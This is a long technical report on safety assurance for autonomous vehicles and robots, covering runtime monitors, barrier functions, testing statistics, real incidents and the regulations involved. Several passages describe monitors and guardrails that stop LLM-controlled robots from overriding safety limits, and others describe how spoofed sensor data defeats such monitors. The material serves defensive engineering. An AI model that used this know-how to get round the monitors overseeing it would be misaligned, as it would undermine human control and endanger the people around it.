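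For machines with more complicated motion, engineers calculate the set of states from which the backup can recover. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did this for a real inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor keeps upright by moving the arm beneath it. A small neural network did the balancing, with a standard controller as its backup. The researchers put the pendulum's two angles and two speeds of rotation into a list, x, and calculated an instability index:

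index = xᵀPx

P is a table of numbers chosen so that the backup should be able to recover from any state with an index below 1. The monitor switched to the backup when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1. With a single threshold, control might have switched rapidly between the two.

In one run, a push sent the network towards instability, and the backup brought the pole back upright. Nesti and colleagues also simulated states at the edge of the safe region, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the backup recovered from every simulated state. They acknowledge that such sampling isn't an absolute guarantee. A single bad command could also carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. A stricter monitor would test the predicted next state, but they left this out because computing time was limited and the problem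 had never occurred in their experiments.

### Correcting actions earlier

A Simplex monitor can leave the learned model alone until the last safe moment and then replace it. Engineers can make smaller corrections sooner with a barrier function, a number h that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The software permits an action only if:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and γ sets how quickly the machine may approach the limit. The closer the machine gets, the more slowly it must approach, and at h = 0 it may not go any further. A machine that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one as long as the inequality holds.

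For the taxi, h could be the gap to the van minus the stopping distance. At a constant 15 metres per second, h shrinks by 15 metres every second. Braking slows this down, because each metre per second of speed that the taxi loses shortens its stopping distance by about 2.7 metres. With γ set to 1 per second, the rule requires the following if the taxi is still travelling at 15 metres per second:

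| Gap to the van | h | Required braking |
|---|---|---|
| 41.75 m | 20 m | None |
| 36.75 m | 15 m | None, but the taxi may not speed up |
| 31.75 m | 10 m | 1.9 m/s² |
| 21.75 m | 0 m | 5.6 m/s² |

The passenger would feel gentle braking that gradually increased, instead of an emergency stop. Engineers can add such a filter to any controller, however they trained it, because it checks each action before the machine carries it out.

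*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that these filters need extra computation, because they have to solve an optimisation problem while the machine is running, and that their commands can chatter (flip rapidly back and forth). It recommends Simplex for machines with little computing power and tight time limits.

### When the distance reading is wrong

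Both methods guarantee safety for the measured state, which may differ from the actual one. Suppose a fault or an intruder makes the taxi's sensor overstate every gap by 5 metres. When the reading reaches 21.75 metres, the van is really 16.75 metres away. The taxi covers 3 metres before the brakes take effect and has 13.75 metres left in which to slow down, so it hits the van at:

√(15² − 2 × 6 × 13.75) = √60 ≈ 7.7 metres per second

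That is about 28 km/h. The monitor has followed its rule exactly, and the proof that 21.75 metres is enough is still correct, so control depends on data integrity.

If the sensor overstates the gap by e metres, the impact speed is √(2 × 6 × e) metres per second, so even a 1-metre error causes a collision at about 3.5 metres per second. Engineers can add a margin to cover normal sensor errors. A 5-metre margin would have prevented the collision in the example, but an intruder who knows the margin can falsify the reading by more than that.

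The monitor can contain an attack on the learned controller if its own readings are protected from that attack. Nesti and colleagues demonstrated this with a self-driving rover in a 20-metre laboratory corridor. They divided its computer into two isolated sections, and only the one with the neural network had internet access. The other contained the monitor, the backup, the lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) and the connection to the motors. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it.

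In a simulated attack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved closer to the walls, but the monitor slowed it down and it finished the course without an emergency stop. The researchers concede that this "might not be a proper cyber-attack". The attack also left the lidar readings intact, so the test doesn't show what would have happened if the monitor had received false distances.

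*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) recommends that a monitor use channels separate from the main system, so that one failure is less likely to affect both. Residual tests and attestation can also help protect the monitor's data and software.

Even without an attack, imperfect sensing weakens these protections. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared filters given the true positions of obstacles with filters that inferred them from camera images, testing each on the same 50 scenes per task. Both kinds reduced collisions compared with no filter. But robots completed more tasks when their filters were given the true positions, with similar or lower collision rates. With the image-based filters, collision rates remained high on two tasks.

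### Where the taxi may drive and how it stops

The 21.75-metre rule also assumes good brakes and a dry road. If ice halves the braking to 3 metres per second every second, the taxi needs 40.5 metres to stop. The company could keep its taxis off icy roads or lower their top speed. At about 10.8 metres per second (39 km/h), the taxi can stop on ice within 21.75 metres. Engineers call the permitted roads, speeds and weather the operational design domain, which confines the taxi to conditions in which the assumptions behind its other limits should hold.

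When the taxi leaves that domain or detects a fault, it needs to reach a state with as little risk as possible, such as standing at the roadside. The safest state depends on the situation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi in San Francisco whose perception software misclassified a situation. The taxi pulled over when it should have stayed where it was, and dragged a pedestrian across the street. Pulling over is usually sensible, so testing that manoeuvre on an empty road would not have revealed the danger.

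A human can also decide whether the machine may continue. After an emergency stop, Nesti and colleagues' rover stayed under the backup's control until an operator acknowledged the stop. This is practical for one rover but can overwhelm the operators of a large fleet. If each of 1,000 taxis sends one help request an hour and each request takes three minutes to handle, the company needs 50 operators who do nothing else. If more cautious settings raise this to six requests an hour, it needs 300. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that deferring to people too often also causes delays. An operator who takes ten seconds to answer can't prevent a crash that is two seconds away, so each taxi also needs an automatic stop.

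### What each kind of test can establish

Engineers can assess these limits in several ways:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The limit holds in every state the model covers | Whether the model matches the real machine and road |
| Search in simulation | Particular failures are possible | How often they happen on roads, and whether there are others |
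| Track test | How real brakes and sensors perform in chosen situations | Rare and unforeseen situations |
| Miles driven | The rate of crashes under the conditions driven | Very rare failures, new software and attacks |
| Count of interventions | Where human drivers felt they had to take over | Whether a crash would have followed |

A proof can cover infinitely many states, which no number of tests can do. But Zheng and colleagues point out that if a pedestrian is missing from the software's representation of a scene, later reasoning can be formally correct and still be wrong about the real scene. They also consider complete proofs about large learned models impractical, so they recommend concentrating on simpler components such as the monitor and the backup.

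Engineers can search in simulation for conditions under which the complete system fails. A program might generate 1,000 scenarios in which a cyclist crosses in front of the taxi, keep those that come closest to a collision, vary the cyclist's speed and position slightly, and repeat. One such tool, MOSAT, uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the most promising scenarios. If the search ends with collisions in 40 of 1,000 scenarios, engineers can study those failures, but they can't infer a crash rate of 4%, because the program deliberately sought out dangerous scenarios. If the search finds no collisions, it may have missed the scenarios that cause them.

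Track tests can check the numbers used in a proof. Nesti and colleagues drove their rover towards a wall at its top speed, about 3 metres per second, to test whether its speed limits left enough room to stop. They had to set the limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. But a few successful runs are weak evidence of reliability. If a taxi stops in time in 20 out of 20 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

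Counts of driver interventions are harder to interpret. A nervous test driver takes over more often than a relaxed one in the same car, and a company can lower its count by choosing easier roads. The records are more useful if engineers simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. If the simulation is realistic, it can show which interventions prevented a crash.

### How many miles are enough

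Road testing seems the most direct way to measure safety, but serious failures are too rare for it to work quickly. In a 2016 report for RAND, a research organisation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far cars would have to drive without a failure to support a claim about their failure rate. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure and C is the desired level of confidence, the number of miles is:

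n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At an earlier US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. The required distance grows as roads become safer. At the early estimate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, reported in Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), the cars would need to drive about 294 million miles without a death.

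A single death would raise the 275 million to about 435 million. Under other statistical methods, a failure is much harder to offset. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) models assessors who interpret the evidence as cautiously as their prior beliefs allow. Under one of its four theorems, no finite amount of failure-free operation restores an assessor's confidence after one failure.

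Commercial fleets now cover such distances. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. For every million miles, its taxis were involved in 0.01 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 gives a 95% range of roughly 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, far below the human rate.

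This is strong evidence about serious crashes on those roads, although it comes from the company. Waymo bases its counts on crash reports that it must file with US regulators, and other researchers can download the data. The evidence about deaths alone is weaker, because the taxis have driven slightly less than the 275 million miles that would be needed even if there had been no deaths. A national death rate is also a poor benchmark for taxis that drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

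The calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that software updates and changing environments can make this false. A strict assessor might restart the mile count after every update. Attacks are a more serious problem, because miles driven without an attack are very weak evidence of how the fleet would behave during one.

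Passengers can learn even less from their own rides. Suppose a passenger takes 1,000 rides of 10 miles each. Her chance of no serious crash is about 99.8% at the human benchmark rate and about 99.99% at Waymo's rate. She would almost certainly have the same experience in either case, so she can't judge from her rides how far to trust the taxi to avoid serious crashes.

Engineers set even stricter targets for the most safety-critical functions. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists a target of one failure per 100 million hours for the highest safety level in ISO 26262. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 300 million failure-free hours, or 34,000 years for one car.

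A monitor can make the task more manageable. Suppose the driving model makes a dangerous mistake at most once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses at most one such mistake in 10,000. If these failures are independent, they happen together at most once in 100 million hours. Engineers could support the claim about the model with about 30,000 failure-free hours, and the claim about the monitor with about 30,000 staged mistakes, all of them caught. But a false distance reading can cause both to fail at once, so the failures are no longer independent and the combined rate could be much higher.

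### Monitors on robots that follow instructions

Some recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers testing a safety filter for such a robot need to measure both how well it protects and how much it hinders the robot's tasks, since a filter that never lets the robot move prevents every collision but also every task. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses simulated tasks with obstacles and measures how often the robot completes the task, how often it hits something, and how often it completes the task without hitting anything. If a robot completes 70 of 100 tasks but hits an obstacle in 30 of those 70, its success rate is 70% and its safe-success rate is 40%.

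*VLPSA* (2026) tested a filter that protects a robot's whole body, again in simulation. The robot had a third as many collisions as with an earlier filter, and about the same rate of safe success. Overall, the robot succeeded more often with either filter than with none, so safety didn't necessarily reduce performance. In one group of tasks, the new filter lowered the success rate but nearly doubled the rate of safe success. Apparently, some of the lost successes were ones in which the robot would have hit something on the way.

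Some collisions remained, although a filter with complete knowledge of the surroundings should in principle prevent all avoidable ones. One reason was that the simulator detects contact using simplified shapes that can be larger than the visible objects. After such contact, the robot may no longer move at the commanded speed, but the filter assumes that it does.

Other robots use a language model to plan a sequence of actions. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks written conditions before and after each action. If the robot violates one, the monitor halts it and rejects all further actions, so the language model can't override the limit. Halting is usually safe for a robot arm at a workbench, but it would be dangerous for a taxi on a railway crossing.

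*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) presents RoboGuard, which addresses the problem that a general rule can mean different things in different places. A designer writes safety rules in ordinary language, one component works out what they require in the robot's surroundings, and another produces a plan that complies. The safeguard is also meant to avoid making the robot less capable when nobody is attacking it. This approach suits robots that do many kinds of work, but interpreting the rules is another step that can go wrong.

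### Specifying acceptable behaviour

Any monitor, proof or test needs a precise statement of what the machine should do. Zheng and colleagues call the shortage of such statements the specification bottleneck. Requirements are scattered across laws, engineering documents, accident reports and people's unstated expectations. Even a simple requirement such as "maintain a safe distance" has no single meaning.

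Suppose the taxi is following a car, with both travelling at 15 metres per second. The safe gap depends on how suddenly the car ahead might stop:

| Assumption about the car ahead | Gap the taxi needs |
|---|---|
| It brakes as hard as the taxi can (6 m/s²) | 3 m |
| It brakes harder (8 m/s²) | 7.7 m |
| It stops instantly, for example by hitting a wall | 21.75 m |

Engineers can prove that the taxi never hits the car ahead under each of these assumptions, but they can't use the proof to choose among them. With a gap of 3 metres, the taxi could crash if the other car had better brakes. With a gap of 21.75 metres, other drivers might keep moving into the space, and the taxi would have to brake each time.

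Rules written for people are also difficult to turn into conditions for a machine. The UK Highway Code tells drivers to move back to the left as soon as they can after overtaking, but not to cut in. Drivers learn from practice what this means in light or heavy traffic, but an engineer has to choose a distance, perhaps a different one for each speed and type of road.

A narrow specification can leave out behaviour that matters to passengers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that runtime checks mostly cover immediate dangers such as collisions or leaving the road. A taxi could pass all of them and still take a route that drains its battery before it arrives. Adding more rules can create conflicts. If a broken-down van fills its lane, the taxi can't obey both "never cross a solid line" and "do not block the road", so someone needs to have decided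 which rule takes priority.

Zheng and colleagues suggest using language models to draft formal specifications from laws and engineering documents. They warn that a draft can be valid logic and still misstate the original requirement or omit an important exception. If a draft leaves out the exception for a broken-down van, engineers could prove that the taxi obeys its specification even though it waits behind the van indefinitely. They therefore recommend that engineers check each draft for consistency, compare it with how the system behaves and have people review it before anyone relies on it.

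## Incidents in deployed systems, and the audits they must pass

Even a carefully reviewed specification can prove wrong once thousands of people depend on the machine. Owners, patients, pilots and regulators must then decide whether to keep relying on it, and they bear the consequences of a bad decision. Real incidents are therefore a useful check on the experiments, although they are not designed studies.

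### The Jeep recall

In July 2015, security researchers publicly showed that they could take control of a Jeep Cherokee remotely. They got in through the multimedia system and reached the steering, throttle and brakes (Chip.pl, *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie*, 2026). The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, received their written report on 20 July. Three days later the maker, Fiat Chrysler, filed a recall for about 1.4 million vehicles. NHTSA had recorded no complaints, crashes or injuries. Matthews's *Jeep Hack* (2015) cites a newspaper report that the company acted under government pressure.

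The main failure was in data integrity, because the car carried out commands from unauthorised people. Behavioural control also failed. The researchers could interfere with how the Jeep's steering wheel and pedals worked, although some survey respondents see these controls as a defence against hackers.

The company applied two remedies. The wireless carrier closed the open connection that the researchers had used, which required nothing from owners. According to the recall notice, reproduced in *Chrysler (fca Us, Llc)*, this step may not have reached every vehicle and did not block other ways in, so each vehicle also needed new software. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows how many vehicles the company had dealt with:

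| Date of report | Vehicles remedied | Share of recall |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

"Remedied" includes vehicles that passed an inspection without needing the fix and vehicles returned to stock, so the number of updates installed is somewhat lower. As of July 2017, the company had not dealt with about 17,100 vehicles that were presumably still on the road.

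These figures are good evidence that the vehicles became harder to attack, but weak evidence of what owners thought. An owner may have accepted the update out of alarm, or because a mechanic offered it during a service. The total rose by 225,000 between July and October 2016, after rising by only 76,000 in the previous quarter. Owners' opinions seem unlikely to have changed suddenly a year after the demonstration. More plausibly, the company changed how it delivered or counted the fix, though the report gives no reason for the increase.

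### Two updates for the same heart patients

In August 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a voluntary recall of 465,000 pacemakers made by Abbott, formerly St. Jude Medical. Morris (2017) reports that hackers could have reprogrammed the pacemakers, and that the FDA advised against removing them because updating their built-in software would fix the flaw. A doctor or technician installs the update in about three minutes by holding a wand over the patient's chest. An attacker could have drained the battery or made the heart beat at the wrong pace, according to Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*. Abbott declined to say how many patients had taken the update.

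More than four years later, only 24% of eligible Abbott pacemakers, defibrillators and other heart devices had been updated, according to an Elsevier press release, *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022). Nearly 100% of the bedside communicators that send data from these devices to doctors had also been updated.

Both updates came from Abbott and addressed related weaknesses, often for the same patients. Abbott could update the communicators remotely, but updating the implants required a clinic visit. Most patients probably never made a decision about the communicator update, so the difference in update rates is not evidence that they trusted one update and rejected the other.

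*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which only 25% of patients received the pacemaker update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. The need for a visit therefore doesn't fully explain why patients went without it. Their doctors may have advised waiting because no attack was known to have harmed a patient, while the update had caused irreversible malfunctions in about 0.003% of devices. That rate would mean about 14 failures if all 465,000 pacemakers had received the update.

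For a patient who fears both outcomes equally, the update is worthwhile if the chance of a harmful attack on an unprotected device exceeds 3 in 100,000. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, so it is hard to say whether patients who declined the update trusted their old software too much. In a later letter to doctors, Abbott (2019) said it expected new programming software to reduce the rate of additional surgery to 0.002%, and it still urged all eligible patients to have the update.

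Leaving the old firmware in place carried a risk unrelated to hackers. The press release describes a woman whose defibrillator shocked her twice without warning. The device had connected to her bedside communicator and disconnected several times in a short period, which it classified as a possible attack. It then switched to a backup mode that delivers a shock for any heart rhythm above 146 beats per minute. She had a history of a rhythm disorder with rates above 150, and Qian and colleagues, the doctors who reported the case, think an episode of it most likely triggered the shocks.

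False alarms of this kind happen most often when a communicator with new software connects to an implant with old firmware. Almost 75% of the affected defibrillators were in that combination, because the software update had reached nearly everyone and the firmware update had not. This was the first reported case, so it shows that such harm is possible but not how often it occurs. It also shows that the choice of backup mode matters, since a simple mode that would protect many patients was dangerous for one whose heart rate regularly exceeded the mode's limit.

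### Cruise and the end of the video

In October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco after a human driver had already hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres (Claims Journal, 2024).

Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for commercial service. The main grounds given in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* were that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the order on driverless testing, officials had watched a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned from another government agency that the car had then moved again, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

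Cruise denied this at the time, and told The Robot Report that it had shown officials the complete video several times. A year later, it admitted to a different deception, giving NHTSA a false record to influence the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. CarPro notes that a separate consent order required Cruise to give NHTSA a plan for reporting crashes properly. The admission makes the company's earlier denial harder to believe, though it doesn't settle what officials saw at the meeting in California.

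Cruise's failure was partly one of behavioural control, because the car made a manoeuvre it should not have made. The false report was a failure of moral integrity. Nobody has suggested that an outsider altered the car's data, and better data integrity would not necessarily have helped. A digital signature can prove that every frame of a video is genuine even if the video ends too soon. The car would also have to sign a record of the full recording's length, so that an official who receives 40 seconds of a 60-second recording knows that some of it is missing. In this case the other agency exposed the missing ending, much as a protected sensor can expose a false reading from an unprotected one.

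The department let Cruise keep its permit to test with a safety driver. Officials' distrust was thus fairly specific, in Lee and See's terms: they were no longer willing to rely on the car alone but would still allow it on the road with a person who could override it.

Less is known about the effect on the public. Ridership in California could not show whether passengers distrusted Cruise, because the suspension had taken its driverless taxis off the road. In *Driverless vehicles are now in hackers' crosshairs*, Combs reports an American Automobile Association poll in which 13% of US drivers trusted self-driving vehicles in 2025, slightly more than the year before. But the poll did not ask about Cruise, and a national average can rise while people in San Francisco become more wary.

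### Cars that others can reach

Early in 2026, two researchers found that they could remotely unlock and start the internet-connected cars of two manufacturers by breaking into the companies' servers. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports that the flaws also exposed the cars' locations and owners' personal details, and that the companies, which the researchers did not name, fixed them quickly.

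Volkswagen took much longer to fix flaws that researchers at PCA Cyber Security found in the Bluetooth software of the ID.4, an electric car. The researchers used them to operate the car's heating, wipers and sunroof, track it and record a conversation inside. Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen* reports that updates for hundreds of thousands of cars were rolling out only 18 months later. Volkswagen said that safety was never at risk. An attacker would have to be near the car and trick someone into accepting a Bluetooth connection, and the demonstration did not include the steering or brakes. Still, wipers that suddenly start on a dry road may distract the driver.

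According to Chip.pl, Srijita Basu and colleagues studied 413 automotive software flaws reported between 2022 and 2024. The share in phone apps, web services and cloud systems had nearly tripled from a decade earlier. Part of the rise may be because researchers now look there more. If the rise is real, the car's own tamper resistance protects less of what matters, because an intruder can send commands through the company's server without tampering with the car. Competing carmakers also buy the same chips, so one supplier's mistake can affect several brands.

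No survey appears to have measured whether these disclosures changed how much people use or trust the cars, but politicians did react to the question of who can access them remotely. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer said that staff, some of them in the Philippines, guide its taxis in unusual situations but do not drive them. Senator Ed Markey objected that this could create "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities" (Tangermann, *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*). Remote staff who can suggest a path around an obstacle improve behavioural control, but an intruder could attack the channel that carries their suggestions.

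*Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze, reports that in June the US Commerce Department refused to let the carmaker Polestar sell its 2027 models, under restrictions on connected-vehicle technology linked to countries that the government considers a threat. If the column is right, officials refused the cars because of who might be able to alter them, and did not need to show that anyone had. The columnist also asks who independently checks Waymo's new taxi. A Chinese company related to Polestar builds the vehicle, and Waymo adds its own sensors and computers in Arizona. Waymo says it shares no software or passenger data with that company.

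### A system that takes the controls from pilots

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System overrides a fighter pilot whose aircraft is about to hit the ground. It levels the wings, pulls up hard and hands back control. It works like the taxi's runtime monitor, except that it monitors a human pilot instead of a learned driving model. Pilots can switch it off, so those who leave it on are choosing to rely on it.

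For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with the system. The pilots' trust depended most on the system rarely intervening when it didn't need to. Its engineers had asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. From these flights, the engineers calculated a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots stop regarding an automatic recovery as premature and the last moment when one can succeed.

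Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 metres per second at an angle of 30 degrees, losing 100 metres of height every second. Pulling up at five times the force of gravity takes roughly another 140 metres. If pilots object to any recovery that begins more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, an automatic recovery system has to begin between about 290 and 140 metres above the ground. Starting higher would annoy the pilots, who might then switch the system off, and starting lower would be too late to prevent a fatal crash.

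The pilots also trusted the system because it was reliable in tests and its manoeuvre was the one they had learned in training. They liked two arrows on the display that move toward each other as a recovery approaches. The arrows are a simple form of explanation, and Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use them to fly closer to the ground than before. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) later found that the cue could change how pilots fly. An accurate explanation can therefore increase risk by encouraging people to use up their safety margin.

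The same field study concluded that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. They remained somewhat sceptical, blamed hardware for some of its faults, and took account of the lives it had saved. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations helped to produce the system, and counting a save requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone. That judgement is fairly safe for an unconscious pilot in a steep dive, but harder for a pilot who may have been about to pull up.

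These results are the best field evidence that people can come to trust a machine that takes control from them. They may not apply to taxi passengers, who have no training, can't test the system and rarely hear about its successes from colleagues. The interviews were also about accidents, not attacks, so they don't show how the pilots would have reacted to tampering with the software.

### What real cases can and can't show

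These cases avoid some weaknesses of laboratory experiments. *Understanding Is Key* points out that such experiments mostly use novices who spend little time with a system and whose incentives are a substitute for real ones. A participant who stops trusting a simulated car loses nothing, whereas California's decision shut down a company's service. Some consequences also take years to appear, such as the trouble between new communicators and old implants, which a one-hour experiment could not have revealed.

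Real cases rarely offer a fair comparison. California's officials learned of a dangerous manoeuvre and of missing footage in the same month, so nobody can tell whether the manoeuvre alone would have led them to suspend the permits. Researchers can't tell whether fear of hacking made Jeep owners more willing to accept an update without knowing the completion rate of a similar recall for an ordinary fault. The two heart-device updates come closest to a controlled comparison, but they differed in medical risk as well as convenience.

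Famous cases are also unrepresentative. Suppose researchers report security flaws in 100 models of car. Ninety-five makers fix them quietly and keep their customers, while five respond badly, make the news and lose customers. Someone who studies only the five would conclude that a security flaw always makes customers lose trust in a company, although this happened in only 5% of cases. Successful attacks that nobody noticed are missing from the record.

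### Which rules cover which property

Regulators try to find such problems before they cause an incident. The rules that apply depend on the machine. Two United Nations regulations cover vehicles in the countries that have adopted them, and carmakers use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 to prepare for the first of these. The IEC 62443 standards cover industrial control systems, such as those in factories and power stations. The EU's Machinery Regulation covers factory robots, its AI Act covers AI uses that it classes as high-risk, and its Cyber Resilience Act covers most other connected products.

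| Rule | Behavioural control | Data and software integrity | Tamper resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Only where an attack could disrupt it | Main subject | Lists physical manipulation as a threat |
| UN Regulation 156 | Safe installation of updates | Software only | Protects the software's identification number |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Through the harm an attack could cause | Main subject | Counts the difficulty of an attack |
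| IEC 62443 | Predetermined safe outputs during an attack | Main subject | Required of some components |
| Machinery Regulation | Stopping and limits on movement | Yes | Mainly tamper evidence |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Article 14 | Article 15 | Little on hardware |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Little | Main subject | Stricter checks for some secure chips |

The Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act largely exclude road vehicles that have their own EU approval rules. Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act don't apply directly to these vehicles either, although EU lawmakers must take their requirements into account when writing new vehicle rules. In the United States, which has not adopted the UN regulations, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A driverless taxi in San Francisco could therefore carry passengers without passing any of the seven.

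### What each audit demands

Under **UN Regulation 155**, a carmaker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has procedures for finding and handling cyber threats. It then submits a risk assessment and test results for each vehicle type to a national approval authority or an appointed testing service, which also tests a sample vehicle. The regulation includes threats to the company's servers, so it covers weaknesses like those that let researchers unlock cars in 2026. Carmakers must deal with flaws within a "reasonable timeframe", but the regulation sets no number of days, so the authority would have to decide whether Volkswagen's 18 months qualifies.

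**UN Regulation 156** requires vehicle makers to protect software updates from manipulation, record which versions belong to each approved vehicle type, and show that a failed update leaves the vehicle safe. An inspector can typically read an identification number from the vehicle and look up the approved software. This resembles attestation but is weaker, because an intruder who changed the software but not the number would pass the check. In the EU, both regulations have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

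Under the IEC 62443 standards, a factory divides its network into zones and chooses a security level for each, from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources). A robot's safety controller might need level 3 and the office printers level 1. At level 2 and above, embedded devices such as controllers need protection against physical tampering. The standards are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them binding. Private organisations issue certificates, and an auditor may examine a component, a complete system or the way a company develops its products.

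The **Machinery Regulation** covers all three properties most directly. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a danger, and a machine must record legitimate and illegitimate changes to its safety software. The maker must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Most makers may assess their own products, but an independent body must examine safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. The regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027.

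Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Makers must also help these people stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine. The overseer is usually an employee of the organisation using the system, so the article doesn't guarantee a stop button for everyone the system could harm. Article 15 requires the system to resist attempts to change how it performs, including attacks on its training data. The maker of an AI system that helps run a power grid prepares technical documentation and usually checks compliance itself.

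The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

The **Cyber Resilience Act** requires makers to protect data, commands and programs from unauthorised changes and to provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Makers may assess most products themselves, but some products, including tamper-resistant processors, need an outside assessment. Under the act, makers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. The act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

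None of these provisions limits how often a protective system may raise a false alarm, though false alarms shocked a heart patient and were the test pilots' main concern. The provisions also would not have required Cruise to show officials the end of a video. An audit of a company's procedures is also weak evidence about a particular vehicle, because a carmaker with an excellent procedure for reviewing passwords may still overlook one.

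### A risk rating worked through

Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate how much harm an attack would do and how feasible it is. Suppose an attacker feeds the taxi a false distance reading that makes it hit a van. The engineers consider four kinds of harm to road users: safety, financial, operational and privacy. A collision could kill someone, so the safety impact is "severe", the highest of four ratings.

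The standard's annexes give an example of a points system for rating feasibility, in which more points mean a more difficult attack. The table compares a taxi whose sensor readings travel through an unprotected network with one whose sensor authenticates its messages and has a sealed housing that the attacker has to open.

| What the attacker needs | Unprotected network | Protected sensor |
|---|---|---|
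| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the taxi | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited, from anywhere: 0 | Moderate, needs physical access: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 13 | 34 |

A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. The team then finds the risk value in a matrix, for which the standard again gives an example:

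| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Protecting the sensor thus reduces the risk from 5 to 2. It can't fall to 1 in this matrix while the impact remains severe.

These numbers are less exact than they look. The unprotected taxi scores 13, one point below the threshold for medium feasibility. If another team decided the attacker needed confidential knowledge, worth 7 points instead of 3, the total would be 17 and the risk 4. Ratings also go out of date. If security researchers published the method, as they often do, a merely proficient attacker (3 points) might repeat it within a week (1 point) using public knowledge (0 points). The total would drop from 13 to 4 without any change to the taxi.

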